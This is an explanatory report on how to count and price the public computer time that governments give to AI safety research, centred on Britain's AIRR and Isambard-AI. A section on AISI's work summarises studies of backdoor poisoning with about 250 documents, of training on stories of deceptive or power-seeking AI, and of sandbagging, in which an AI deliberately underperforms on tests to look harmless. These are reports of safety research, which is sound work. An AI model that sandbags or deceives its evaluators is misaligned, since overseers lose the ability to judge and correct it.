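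Emma Hindley, the official responsible for AIRR, described the scheme more broadly on *Node to Node*, a podcast from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which runs Isambard-AI. She said its purpose was to advance science in general rather than specific areas, and mentioned fundamental research on AI among its uses. Her description fits the Gateway route. It is harder to reconcile with the large calls, where applicants could get a hundred times as much computing but had to address the government's priorities.

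Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, said on the same podcast that Isambard-AI is now always full and that every call attracts requests for far more computer time than is available. The eight million hours in the 2026 open call would have covered 160 projects of the smallest permitted size or five of the largest.

The 2026 call used distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. Each applicant had to review up to five others, and UKRI automatically rejected anyone who missed the review deadline. UKRI then sorted the proposals into three tiers. Top-tier proposals had priority for computer time, and a partly random draw could decide which middle-tier proposals received what was left. Because applicants reviewed one another, safety researchers' reviewers probably came mostly from the priority sciences and might know little about AI safety. The government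 can also pause a successful project to make room for urgent national work.

### Conditions for companies

Free computer time can count as a subsidy when a company receives it, so AIRR applies rules to businesses that it doesn't apply to universities. In the 2026 open call, companies had to list the full costs of their project, and the awarded compute could make up only a limited share of those costs. For feasibility studies and industrial research, the limit was 70 per cent for small companies and 60 per cent for medium-sized ones. For experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the limits were 45 and 35 per cent.

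For example, a small company planning an industrial research project with eligible costs of £1 million, including compute, could receive up to £700,000 of that as AIRR computer time and would have to cover the other £300,000 itself. Officials must put a price on a GPU-hour to apply this limit. The subsidy rules therefore require a valuation for company awards that academic awards don't need, even though both may use the same machine.

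The cloud pilot is easier to value because its credits are in pounds. In its *Cloud access call* (2026), the UK government planned to choose around 20 small and medium-sized companies, which could spend their credits with approved cloud providers. At the maximum of £400,000 each, the pilot would cost about £8 million. Assessors scored applications partly on additionality, meaning the difference AIRR's support would make. The government expects both successful and unsuccessful applicants to take part in the evaluation, though they can withdraw at any point. If enough stay, the government may be able to compare companies that received credits with similar ones that did not.

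Start-ups can also get computer time through Sovereign AI, a government fund of up to £500 million that invests in British AI companies. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* puts the awards at up to a million GPU-hours per company. In its first three months the programme received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is about 17 months of Isambard-AI's maximum output. The government responded in June 2026 by doubling the compute set aside for these companies. The applicants' projects included frontier models, cybersecurity tools and drug discovery platforms. A start-up working on AI safety could apply, but it would have to show that it was worth investing in.

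### The capacity reserved for AISI

AISI doesn't have to compete in these calls. The *UK Compute Roadmap* divides AIRR's capacity into three tracks, one for general use, one for scientific research that serves national priorities, and one for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, the government team behind the fund. Action 5 of the Roadmap is to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for AISI and the Unit.

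The Roadmap lists three uses for AISI's capacity: evaluating foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and analysing the risks of frontier AI. It says that AISI needs to work independently and at scale, on reliable machines in a secure environment. AISI decides how to divide its capacity between projects, based on its own needs and plans.

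Neither Action 5 nor AIRR's later call pages give the size of the guarantee, either in GPU-hours or as a percentage of the machines. Even one per cent of Isambard-AI's maximum output would be about 477,000 GPU-hours a year, nearly ten times the 50,000 hours that Hegde's team at New York University received from NAIRR. If AISI had 10 per cent, its yearly share would be more than half of what the government offered to everyone in the 2026 open call. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show how much an estimate of British support for safety research depends on the unpublished figure. An analyst would also have to decide whether to count the capacity AISI reserves or only the hours it uses.

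The arrangement is older than the Roadmap. *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), a set of slides from the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), part of UKRI, includes a diagram of how Isambard-AI's managers would divide access. The diagram lists AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, separately from the government's allocation schemes and from shares for the University of Bristol and the National Composites Centre, where the machine stands. The slides date from April, more than a year before the full machine opened. The Roadmap therefore seems to have turned an existing practice into a formal commitment.

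Reserving capacity helps safety work because an institute that tests new models can't always wait for the next call for applications, and a panel that favours fusion or medicine might turn it down. Now that Isambard-AI is full, each reservation leaves less computer time for other users, including safety researchers who apply from outside government.

### What AISI runs on Isambard-AI

AISI has used Isambard-AI since the earliest pilots, according to an abstract by AISI's Jason Gwartz in *Isambard Summit 2026* (Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, 2026), a draft conference programme. Its staff use the machine for everyday programming and for large jobs that train or adapt models. Gwartz adds that AI coding agents have sped up this work. An agent that writes and launches experiments can use up computer time faster than a person, so AISI may need more computer time even without more staff.

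The University of Bristol describes two projects in more detail. In one, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to find out how easily someone could poison a language model. Companies train these models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where anyone can publish, so an attacker could post documents that teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular signal. The team found that about 250 such documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes. Most researchers had assumed that a larger model would need more, because it learns from more text.

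That result depended on plenty of computer time, because the team was studying pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, and had to compare models of different sizes. A university group with four GPUs could have tested small models, but would have struggled to show that the number of documents stays about the same as models grow. The finding means that developers can't rely on the quantity of clean data for protection.

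The other project came from Geodesic Research, an outside safety group that worked with AISI. Geodesic wanted to know whether training a model on stories about dangerous AI makes it more likely to behave dangerously. It trained language models from scratch to control all their training data, and added invented news, research articles and fiction about AI. Models trained on text about badly behaved AI showed more deception and power-seeking, and those trained on positive examples showed less. Synthetic text about well-behaved AI had a strong effect even at 0.1 per cent of the training data. According to Bristol, OpenAI has since used Geodesic's datasets in its own experiments.

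AISI can also pass computer time on to groups outside government. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), Geodesic thanks AISI for access to Isambard-AI and says the work would not have been possible without it. The acknowledgements also mention API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, and financial support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. A search for cash funding would probably find only Coefficient Giving's support and miss the government's contribution.

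A third AISI study, on the summit programme, concerns sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. A dangerous model might do this to appear harmless. AISI used a game between two teams to test ten methods of detecting it. None was reliable enough to solve the problem, and the more effective ones needed deep access to the model, which outside evaluators often lack. Researchers who run an openly available model on their own computers have that access. Public compute can therefore support experiments that API credits can't, because an API normally returns only a model's answers.

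Universities also do some safety-related work on Isambard-AI, so a list of AISI's projects alone would be incomplete. The programme's session on AI security includes Yali Du of King's College London, whose team studies how hundreds of AI agents behave when each can gain by acting selfishly. Newer models sometimes produced worse results for the group than older ones did. It is unclear from the programme how the team got its computer time.

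Bristol's collection of ten user stories does not give the number of GPU-hours for its two safety projects, the poisoning study and Geodesic's project. It lists 50,000 GPU-hours for a project on financial forecasting, 180,000 for one on human movement, more than half a million for language models in Welsh and other British languages, and a million for dementia research.

Acknowledgements in papers don't show how much computing each project used. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a study of training on historical text, gives a reference number for Isambard-AI, but that number identifies the funding for the whole service, as ACCESS grant numbers do in American papers. Cambridge asks Zenith's users to cite similar references. An analyst can search for these references to find papers whose research used AIRR, but would still have to ask the researchers or the centres for the amounts.

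### Canada, the European Union and India

Other governments help people get compute in different ways, and the method affects how visible the support is. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund reimburses small and medium-sized businesses for part of what they spend on cloud computing. The federal government set aside up to C$300 million for the fund in 2024. When it opened in 2025, it covered up to two-thirds of the cost of Canadian cloud services and up to half the cost of foreign ones.

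This leaves a record much like a grant's, because the government pays a sum to a named company. The fund has no category for safety. A company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour could apply, but a university laboratory could not. Canadian academics instead compete for free time on national research computers, which raises the same counting problems as AIRR.

The European Union offers free supercomputer time through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which it funds with participating countries. EuroHPC buys the machines, places them at centres across Europe and awards time on them to researchers and companies. Some of these centres also host AI Factories, which provide training and technical help, particularly to start-ups and small businesses. Companies can request anything from a small trial allocation to more than 50,000 GPU-hours.

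Safety projects can apply for time on EuroHPC machines through the calls for AI research, where they compete with other subjects. Successful applicants get the computer time free and receive no money. The main public record is EuroHPC's list of awarded projects. An analyst could search it for safety research and try to estimate the cost of the computer time, but would also have to divide that cost between the EU and the country that hosts the machine. According to the Roadmap, British researchers and companies can also use EuroHPC machines, through the UK's membership and its association with the EU's research programme. A British safety group could therefore receive public computer time that appears in no British scheme's records.

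India subsidises the price of renting chips. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, private cloud companies bid to supply chips at agreed rates. Approved start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies rent them at a discount, and the government pays the supplier up to 40 per cent of the cost. In 2025 officials put the average subsidised price at about 65 rupees an hour, less than one US dollar. A separate strand of the mission, for "safe and trusted" AI, has funded work on subjects such as bias and deepfake detection. Researchers on these projects could also apply for the subsidised chips.

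Suppose a safety company needs computing that would cost £90,000 at market price, and qualifies for the maximum support in each system. If the computer time is free, the company pays nothing and receives no cash, so a tally of grants shows zero. If two-thirds of the cost is repaid, it spends £90,000 and gets £60,000 back, which the tally can include. With a 40 per cent subsidy, it pays £54,000 and the government pays the other £36,000 to a cloud company. That payment is public spending, but a search for grants to safety organisations would miss it.

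| Design | Example | Who pays whom | Record it leaves | Route for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | AIRR's open calls; EuroHPC | The government pays for the machine; the user pays nothing | Project lists and acknowledgements, often without hours | Open to safety projects, usually without priority |
| Reserved capacity | AISI's part of AIRR | The government pays for the machine; AISI allocates its share | Acknowledgements and project descriptions; no published total | Direct, for AISI and groups it supports |
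| Subsidised price | IndiaAI Mission | The user pays a reduced price; the government pays the supplier the rest | Payments to cloud companies | Open to researchers and start-ups |
| Reimbursement | Canada's AI Compute Access Fund | The company pays the supplier; the government repays part | Cash payment to a named company | Small and medium-sized companies only |

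## Deciding which computer time counts as safety research

An analyst counting the computer time that a public scheme gives to safety research needs to know how many hours its projects used and what share of those hours went to safety. Announcements rarely include either figure. They more often give the size of a machine, the amount promised or the number of projects, and using one of these instead can make the support look many times larger or smaller than it was.

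### Built, reserved, allocated and used

Announcements about public computing can refer to any of four quantities:

- Capacity built is the time a machine could supply if every chip ran nonstop.
- Capacity reserved or pledged is the part that an owner or donor promises to a particular group or purpose.
- Time allocated is what a scheme grants to individual projects.
- Time used is what those projects' programs actually consume.

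Isambard-AI could supply at most about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. When it opened in July 2025, TechInformed reported that around 5 per cent of the system was for the University of Bristol's own research, or up to 2.4 million GPU-hours a year. Individual allocations are far smaller. One team, from the University of Southampton and the Rosalind Franklin Institute, was training AI to trace structures in three-dimensional images of the placenta. Laura Shemilt of the institute said at the launch that the team had used around 30 per cent of its 13,000 hours, which is about 3,900. A list of awards would show the full 13,000. The team may well have used the rest later, so a fair count would use the figure from the end of the project.

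Use also fell far short of capacity in the machine's first, much smaller phase, which had 168 chips. According to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used*, almost 60 research projects used around 100,000 GPU-hours between January and early June 2025. That is roughly 16 per cent of the 625,000 or so GPU-hours the chips would have supplied running nonstop. This was a pilot service, and AISI and the centre's own staff may have used time that the project total leaves out. An estimate of the projects' use based on the number of chips would still have been about six times too high.

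Better figures exist for ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer for general science. ARCHER2's *Monthly Reporting* (2026) covers April to June 2026, when the machine had about 12.8 million units of time available. Projects held allocations for 97 per cent of that time, but use charged to those allocations came to only 76 per cent. Total use was 91 per cent, because researchers can run some work without spending their allocation, for example in a low-priority queue.

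Individual projects varied much more. Over 40 accounts with an allocation used nothing that quarter, including one allocated more than 64,000 units. Another project used twenty times its allocation, and nearly all of that use was uncharged. ARCHER2 calculates the quarterly figures by spreading each allocation evenly over its full period, so some of the inactive teams may have run their programs earlier or later. Even so, a safety project's allocation could overstate or understate the time it used.

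### The £1.5 billion claim

The largest possible error is to value a safety organisation's access to a machine at the cost of the whole machine. For example, UK AISI's website lists among the institute's resources £66 million a year in funding and "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of compute. That compute covers AIRR and the government's exascale programme, which was to build a computer capable of a billion billion calculations a second. Counting the full £1.5 billion as support for AISI would value its computer access at over twenty times its annual funding.

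The £1.5 billion was the government's planned spending on computing for researchers and companies in general. In November 2023 the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, announced a further £500 million over two years. The Treasury said this brought total planned investment in compute to more than £1.5 billion, according to Times Higher Education's *Autumn statement*. The total probably consisted of three items:

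- £300 million for the first phase of AIRR, which UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* describes;
- the new £500 million to expand AIRR;
- £800 million for an exascale computer in Edinburgh.

These add up to £1.6 billion. DSIT's *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor's 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023) said the £500 million would give scientists, start-ups and small businesses access to computing, and mentioned climate change and new drugs as subjects. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper published the same month, promised the institute priority access to AIRR but did not specify an amount of time or money.

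In August 2024 the new Labour government dropped the £800 million for Edinburgh and the £500 million for AIRR, according to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. DSIT said the previous government had promised this money but never allocated it in the department's budget. The £300 million for AIRR's first phase was already in place and went ahead, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. That was less than a fifth of the total originally planned. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024).

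AISI nevertheless kept the £1.5 billion figure on its web page, which uses the name the institute adopted in February 2025, six months after the cancellation. GrantForward, a website for finding research funding, has an older version of the text, written when the institute had just over 30 technical staff instead of more than 100. It gives the same figure.

The UK government replaced the old plans in its Compute Roadmap of July 2025. The £1 billion expansion of AIRR and up to £750 million for a different Edinburgh supercomputer, due in 2027, bring planned spending on public computing above £1.5 billion again. Much of that money is for machines that don't exist yet. The Roadmap guarantees AISI time on AIRR but not on the Edinburgh machine.

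Even if the government had built every machine, AISI's access would not be worth £1.5 billion, because priority access puts an organisation near the front of a queue that many others share. Sadaf Alam of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing reports in *AIRRPORT* (2026) that about 900 projects had used AIRR's new online portal by February 2026. If an analyst credited each of them with the whole £225 million cost of Isambard-AI, the total would exceed £200 billion. The users' shares of a machine can't add up to more than 100 per cent. If AISI used 5 per cent of Isambard-AI over the machine's lifetime, its share of the £225 million would be about £11 million.

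### Three ways to find the safety share

An analyst can estimate safety research's share of a scheme's computer time from the number of projects, the hours they used, or the scheme's own subject labels, and the results can differ widely. In this invented example, ten projects use a total of one million GPU-hours, and one of the scheme's subject labels is "safety and reliability".

| Project | GPU-hours used | Safety research? | Has the label? |
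|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether language models deceive users | 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Tracing how a model reaches its answers | 20,000 | Yes | No |
| Making crop forecasts more reliable | 90,000 | No | Yes |
| Detecting faults in power stations | 130,000 | No | Yes |
| Six projects in medicine, physics and chemistry | 750,000 | No | No |

Two of the ten projects (20 per cent) are safety research, and they used 30,000 hours (3 per cent of the total). Three projects have the label, which is 30 per cent of projects and 23 per cent of hours, but only one of them is safety research. An analyst who knew only the project counts and the total hours might credit safety research with 20 per cent of the hours, or 200,000, which is nearly seven times the true figure.

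Real projects differ in size at least as much. The average project on the first phase of Isambard-AI used about 1,700 GPU-hours, while the human-movement team at the University of Bristol later used more than all the first-phase projects combined. Safety projects are not always the smaller ones. Hegde's team at New York University received ten times as many hours from NAIRR as David Baker did for protein research, though the two allocations were on different machines, which may measure hours differently.

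The total number of projects can also be unclear. Narayan told Parliament in February 2026 that more than 350 projects were "actively running" on Isambard-AI the month before. Later in February, Alam gave a figure of 900 for the portal, which is probably higher because it included finished projects and other machines. Two analysts could use the same list of safety projects and get very different shares because they used different totals.

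ARCHER2's figures show how much the choice of measure can matter in practice. The machine groups some of its accounts by the research council responsible for them, and one of these councils, the Natural Environment Research Council, covers environmental science. The council's share of the machine from April to June 2026 was:

| Measure | Environmental council's share |
|---|---|
| Project accounts | Under 2% |
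| Time allocated | 24% |
| Time used | 19% |
| Separate jobs run | 49% |

The council has only three accounts, but each belongs to a large consortium, and one of them runs a great many small jobs. All four percentages are correct, but the share of time used is the relevant one for valuing in-kind support because it is closest to what the council's researchers received. A count of projects is useful for other purposes, such as finding out how many safety groups a scheme reaches.

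### Testing the labels

Subject labels are convenient because the projects are already sorted. But schemes create the labels to organise applications and meetings, so the categories may not match an analyst's definition of safety.

One of NAIRR's focus areas is research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy". A project on protecting patients' records and one on stopping a language model from helping to make weapons could both belong there. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* also lists work with sensitive data, "including privacy-preserving methods", among the focus areas that cut across fields. Two similar privacy projects could therefore get different labels, and only one would count as safety.

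NAIRR's annual meeting in March 2026 used yet another set of categories. Internet2's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Annual Meeting* lists six tracks for short project talks, including "Engineering, Safety, and Trustworthy AI". A talk on designing aircraft parts and one on preventing chatbots from giving dangerous advice could both fit this track. A researcher who studies how large models come to deceive people might have chosen the track on developing foundation models instead. Counting the talks in the safety track could therefore include a lot of ordinary engineering and still miss some safety research.

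The British government has defined these terms more carefully. DSIT's 2023 policy paper on the institute defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether physical, psychological, social or economic, and AI security as protecting AI systems from attack. An analyst could use these definitions to separate projects that NAIRR groups together. But they are broad enough that research on biased hiring software would count as safety, which people who reserve the word for catastrophic risks would reject.

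Labels also depend on what applicants gain from them. The NAIRR Pilot judged applications to its first call partly on how well they fitted the theme of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so a team working on medical images had a reason to emphasise reliability. In AIRR's 2026 open call, proposals scored better if they matched priorities such as fusion and medicine, which gave applicants a reason to play down reliability. A fall in the share labelled as safety research from one call to the next might mean only that applicants had changed how they described their work.

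AIRR's large calls had no safety label, so this method would give them a safety share of zero, even if some of the successful projects under "fundamental AI research" or "national security" were clearly about safety.

### A borderline award

Reading each project's abstract avoids most of these problems, but some projects remain hard to classify. One is the University of Utah's first-round NAIRR project, "An Empirical Evaluation of Accuracy, Robustness and Bias of Compressed Language Model". The university reports that Vivek Srikumar's team received 20,000 hours on Delta, while Bates names the machine as DeltaAI, a different computer at the same centre. The team may have moved between the two, but anyone pricing the hours would need to know which chips it used.

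The team planned to test several methods of shrinking a language model so that it could run on a phone, or on a laptop with no internet connection. Shrinking a model changes the numerical parameters it learned during training, which can make it perform worse.

There is a good case for counting the project as safety research. Two of the three properties in its title are robustness and bias, and a model that is biased or not robust can harm people. The project also fits the first aim on the NAIRR Pilot's list of safety topics, testing and evaluating AI systems. Compression might weaken a model's safeguards without making its ordinary answers noticeably worse, so a company could release an unsafe model without realising it. Once a model runs on a disconnected laptop, its developer cannot monitor how people use it, so testing it beforehand matters more.

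The case against counting this work as safety research is that its goal is engineering. According to the university, the challenge is to find a method that makes models meaningfully smaller without spoiling what they have learned. A company selling phones would pursue that goal even if it had no interest in safety. Bates adds that the evaluation may speed up the adoption of compressed models, which would give more people access to capable AI. Nearly every AI project also measures accuracy, the first property in the title.

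On balance, the project belongs in a broad count of safety research but not a narrow one. It tests for real harms, but its main aim seems to be making smaller models useful. Counting only the runs that tested robustness and bias, and leaving out those that tested accuracy, would be more precise in theory. But the team has to compress each model before testing it and can use the same compressed model for all three tests, so any division of the compression time would be arbitrary.

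The decision noticeably changes the total because so few awards have published amounts. Hegde's 50,000 hours on Delta are clearly safety research. Adding Utah's 20,000 hours raises the total by 40 per cent. It is better to publish a range of 50,000 to 70,000 hours and name the project that accounts for the difference, so that readers who define safety research differently can adjust the total.

### Whether idle reserved time counts

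A different problem is that some of AISI's guaranteed time on AIRR may go unused. One argument for counting the unused hours is that they insure against delay. If AISI had to wait several weeks for computer time to test a new model, the company might release it before the institute had finished. Isambard-AI's first open call drew enough demand to fill the machine for a year, according to TechInformed, so without a reservation AISI might have to join a queue or interrupt somebody else's work. Reserving the hours also takes something away from other researchers, who can't plan to use them.

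The UK government gives this argument some support in the Roadmap, where it criticised earlier schemes for putting machine utilisation ahead of research results. A machine in constant use may serve its most urgent users badly.

The argument against counting unused hours is that idle chips do no research. If those hours counted, a government could double its recorded support for safety by doubling the reservation, even if AISI ran no more experiments. An institute that left half of its reserved time unused would also appear as well supported as one that used all of the same reservation.

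A computing centre can lend unused reserved time to other users on the condition that they stop when the owner needs it. ARCHER2's low-priority queue shows that researchers will accept time on less favourable terms. Uncharged use, which includes that queue, took up about 16 per cent of the machine's available time between April and June 2026. If AIRR lends AISI's spare hours to fusion researchers, counting those hours as support for safety would credit the same time to two subjects.

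Suppose AISI reserves a million GPU-hours, uses 600,000 itself, lends 300,000 to other researchers and leaves 100,000 idle. A count of computer time for safety research should include the 600,000. The 300,000 it lends should be counted under whatever subjects the borrowers study. An analyst can report the idle 100,000 on a separate line as reserve capacity, because adding them to the research total would hide how much of the reserved time went unused.

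### What operators would need to publish

Scheme operators could settle most of these questions by publishing a few more figures:

- the hours allocated to each project and the hours it had used by the end, with the type of chip;
- an abstract for each project, its main subject, and a second subject if it has one;
- the written definition of safety that the scheme applied, and a list of the projects that staff found hard to classify;
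- the size of each reservation, and how many of its hours the holder used, lent or left idle.

Staff should choose the subjects themselves, using the same definition for every call, because applicants have reasons to describe their work to suit current priorities.

Much of this information already exists. Alam reports that AIRR's portal lets the bodies that award time track how projects use it, and that the portal can produce accounts on demand. NAIRR publishes abstracts, and its project teams write final reports. NSF could add a question about the hours used to those reports. ARCHER2 publishes allocations and use for every project account each quarter, but it identifies projects only by award type and codes such as "e878", so readers can't tell what most of them study. Publishing abstracts like NAIRR's next to usage figures like ARCHER2's would let anyone calculate the safety share under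 their own definition.

AISI has a good reason to keep some details private, since a list of its experiments might reveal which models it was testing or which weaknesses it had found. Publishing only the total GPU-hours it used each year would avoid that problem and fill the largest gap in any count of British computer time for safety research.

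## Putting a price on computer time

To value GPU-hours in money, an analyst has to choose a price, and the same hour on the same chip can have several. For the H100, the Nvidia chip that many AI researchers use, the prices below range from about £0.23 to more than £9 an hour, mostly because people mean different things by "worth".

### Five prices for the same hour

Each of these prices suits a different question:

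- List price: what does a supplier charge a customer who has no discount?
- Negotiated market price: what do customers of a similar size actually pay?
- Full cost: what does the provider spend on supplying the hour, including a share of the equipment, staff and power?
- Marginal cost: how much more does the provider spend because it supplied one extra hour?
- Avoided cost: what would the project have paid for computing if it had not received free time?

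List prices are the easiest to find, but they go out of date quickly. In November 2024, workshop slides from ExCALIBUR (2024), a British programme on software for supercomputers, compared part of Isambard-AI with an Amazon cloud machine. Amazon charged about $100 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, or $12.50 an hour per chip. The comparison is fair because each of Isambard-AI's superchips contains an H100, though with more memory than Amazon's, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) converts £225 million to about $300 million, or $1.33 to the pound. At that rate, Amazon's price was about £9.38 an hour per chip.

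In June 2025 Amazon cut its price for these machines by about 44 per cent, which brought an H100 down to roughly $7 (£5.25) an hour. A list price is therefore of little use without its date, because applying the 2024 price to hours that researchers used after the cut would overstate their list-price value by nearly 80 per cent.

Many customers pay less than Amazon's list price. In 2025 smaller cloud companies advertised H100s for roughly $2 to $3 an hour, and large customers who commit to a year or more can usually negotiate a discount. These contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders must estimate what these customers pay. The examples below use $2.50 (£1.88) an hour as a rough market price.

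The marginal cost of computer time depends on whether the machine has spare capacity. If chips would otherwise stand idle, one more hour costs the provider little more than electricity. This was probably close to the case in AIRR's early months. Salmon reports that the consultancy London Economics found in the official evaluation that capacity was enough to meet demand during the period it studied, but that demand was starting to appear "constrained by system capacity". On a full machine, giving an hour to one project takes it from another, so the cost is the value of the research that the other team could not do.

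Avoided cost is the hardest to observe because it depends on what a laboratory would have bought without the support. In evidence published with the Compute Roadmap, DSIT (2025) justified public computing partly because commercial cloud costs are "prohibitively high". If that is right, many teams would have bought little or no cloud time. A laboratory with £20,000 to spend on computing could rent about 10,700 GPU-hours at £1.88 each. Giving it 50,000 free hours saves it £20,000, and the other 39,300 hours allow research it could not have afforded. A laboratory with no computing budget would save nothing, although the free time might make the biggest difference there. Avoided cost is therefore a poor measure of how much support a laboratory received.

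Researchers without free computer time may use local machines rather than the cloud. Salmon describes a survey by another consultancy, Technopolis, in which almost half of the users of advanced computing used local or private machines. According to DSIT, one H100 can cost up to £36,000. At that price, a chip kept busy 80 per cent of the time for five years costs about £1.03 per hour of use. The laboratory would also have to pay for a server, cooling, electricity and someone to maintain the equipment.

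### What an hour on Isambard-AI costs

Isambard-AI's full cost per GPU-hour can be estimated from published figures and a few assumptions. Its 5,448 chips could supply 47.7 million GPU-hours a year (5,448 × 8,760 hours). Spreading the £225 million cost evenly over five years gives £45 million a year, or £0.94 per GPU-hour. If researchers use only 80 per cent of those hours, or 38.2 million, the cost rises to £1.18 per hour used.

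Five years is a reasonable life for a public supercomputer. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) evaluated ARCHER2 over a five-year operational period starting in 2021, and researchers were still using it in mid-2026. But AI chips improve faster than other scientific hardware, so a shorter life is also worth testing. Spreading the £225 million over three years gives £75 million a year and raises the cost at 80 per cent use to £1.96 an hour.

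These figures leave out power and staff. The University of Bristol has not published a total running cost for Isambard-AI, but Nvidia describes it as a 5-megawatt system. At full power all year, it would use 43.8 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about £11 million at an assumed 25p per kilowatt-hour. The actual bill could be higher because the university pays a premium for renewable energy, or lower because the machine won't always draw its full 5 megawatts.

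The Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI has around 35 staff. If each costs £80,000 a year, including pension and other employment costs, the total is £2.8 million. Some of them probably spend time on the university's other machines, so this figure may be slightly too high. Power and staff together come to about £13.8 million a year.

| Assumed life and use | Construction only, per GPU-hour | With power and staff |
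|---|---|---|
| Five years, every hour used | £0.94 | £1.23 |
| Five years, 80% used | £1.18 | £1.54 |
| Three years, every hour used | £1.57 | £1.86 |
| Three years, 80% used | £1.96 | £2.32 |

A rough check suggests that the estimated running cost of £13.8 million a year is about right. The UK government's expected investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030 is £50 million to £100 million more than the published costs of AIRR's first stage. If the difference is for running the machines, it comes to £10 million to £20 million a year over five years. The estimate falls within that range, although it covers only the larger machine.

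The estimate of £1.54 an hour could still be too high or too low. If the £225 million already includes some early running costs, they have been counted twice. The estimate also leaves out maintenance contracts and the cost of tying up public money for several years. At the 3.5 per cent rate that the Treasury has long used to compare present and future spending, £225 million over five years is equivalent to £49.8 million a year instead of £45 million, which would raise the cost of an hour to £1.67.

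The cost per hour also depends on the assumed rate of use. Isambard-AI's managers say the machine is now always full, and at 90 per cent use an hour would cost about £1.37. The examples below still use £1.54, because every large machine loses some time to maintenance and failed jobs. In Isambard-AI's first months, when many chips were idle, each hour that researchers used cost far more.

### One allocation at every price

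NYU Tandon reported that Chinmay Hegde's safety project at New York University received 50,000 GPU-hours from the NAIRR Pilot. The table shows what an allocation of that size would be worth on Isambard-AI. The avoided cost is based on the laboratory with £20,000 to spend.

| Price | Per GPU-hour | 50,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| List price, Amazon, November 2024 | £9.38 | £469,000 |
| List price, Amazon, after the June 2025 cut | £5.25 | £262,500 |
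| Negotiated market price, assumed | £1.88 | £94,000 |
| Full cost, three-year life, 80% use | £2.32 | £116,000 |
| Full cost, five-year life, 80% use | £1.54 | £77,000 |
| Marginal cost, with chips otherwise idle | £0.23 | £11,500 |
| Avoided cost | Depends on the laboratory | £20,000 |

The old list price is about six times the five-year full cost. Amazon has to make a profit, pay for marketing and customer service, and keep machines ready for people who may want them for only an hour. The customer pays extra for that flexibility. Isambard-AI's users apply in advance, so its operators can plan months ahead and keep the chips busier.

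The gap between full cost and the assumed market price is much smaller. If Isambard-AI lasts only three years, an hour on it costs more than the assumed market price, so analysts shouldn't assume that public machines are always cheaper. It might still be worth buying, because renting thousands of connected chips at once is much harder than renting a few separate ones.

The marginal cost in the table is the electricity for one chip and its share of the rest of the machine, about 0.92 kilowatts at 25p per kilowatt-hour. Even this is slightly too high, because idle chips also use some power.

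Full cost is the best of the five for tallying public spending, because pricing every hour researchers use this way gives a total equal to what the government paid to buy and run the machine. Using the 2024 list price for Isambard-AI would give about £358 million a year at 80 per cent use, more than the machine cost to build. Market price is a better guide to what a researcher received, because it is the amount that would have bought the same computer time.

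Market price is also the practical choice for company donations, since outsiders can't see the companies' costs. NSF gave no dollar value for Voltage Park's donation of a million H100 GPU-hours. The donation is worth $2.5 million at $2.50 an hour and $12.5 million at Amazon's 2024 list price. Voltage Park may have spent much less than either amount if the chips would otherwise have been idle.

London Economics found that ARCHER2 returned £8.30 for every £1 of public funding. Multiplying the £77,000 full cost by 8.3 would give £639,000, but that is an estimate of what the research might do for the economy, not another price for the computer time. Tallies record grants at the amount the funder paid, even though grants also produce benefits.

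### Official rules for valuing free computer time

Governments and accounting bodies already have rules for valuing free goods and services. They wrote these rules for different purposes, and some are meant to prevent overvaluation while others are meant to prevent undervaluation.

When a funder expects a university to contribute some of a project's cost (cost sharing), American grant rules let the university count donated goods and services towards its share. The university benefits from valuing these donations highly, so federal regulation 2 CFR 200.306 sets upper limits. A grant recipient can't value donated property above its fair market value, or loaned equipment above its fair rental value. Time on somebody else's chips most resembles loaned equipment, so the limit would be the going rate for renting similar chips.

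The same regulation generally stops a recipient from counting as its own share a contribution that the federal government paid for under another award. Hegde's hours probably couldn't be counted, because NSF pays for Delta, the supercomputer his team used. A university might be able to count 50,000 hours from Voltage Park at the market rate, up to about $125,000, though the computer time could be equally valuable to the researchers in both cases.

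In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board requires non-profits to record the gifts in kind they receive at fair value, which is broadly the price in an ordinary sale between independent parties. They can also treat free use of a facility as a contribution. Since 2020 the board has required non-profits to show gifts of goods and services separately from cash and to explain how they valued them. A non-profit safety group that received donated computer time could value it at list price only if similar customers paid that price. State universities follow different standards, so two laboratories with the same allocation may report it differently.

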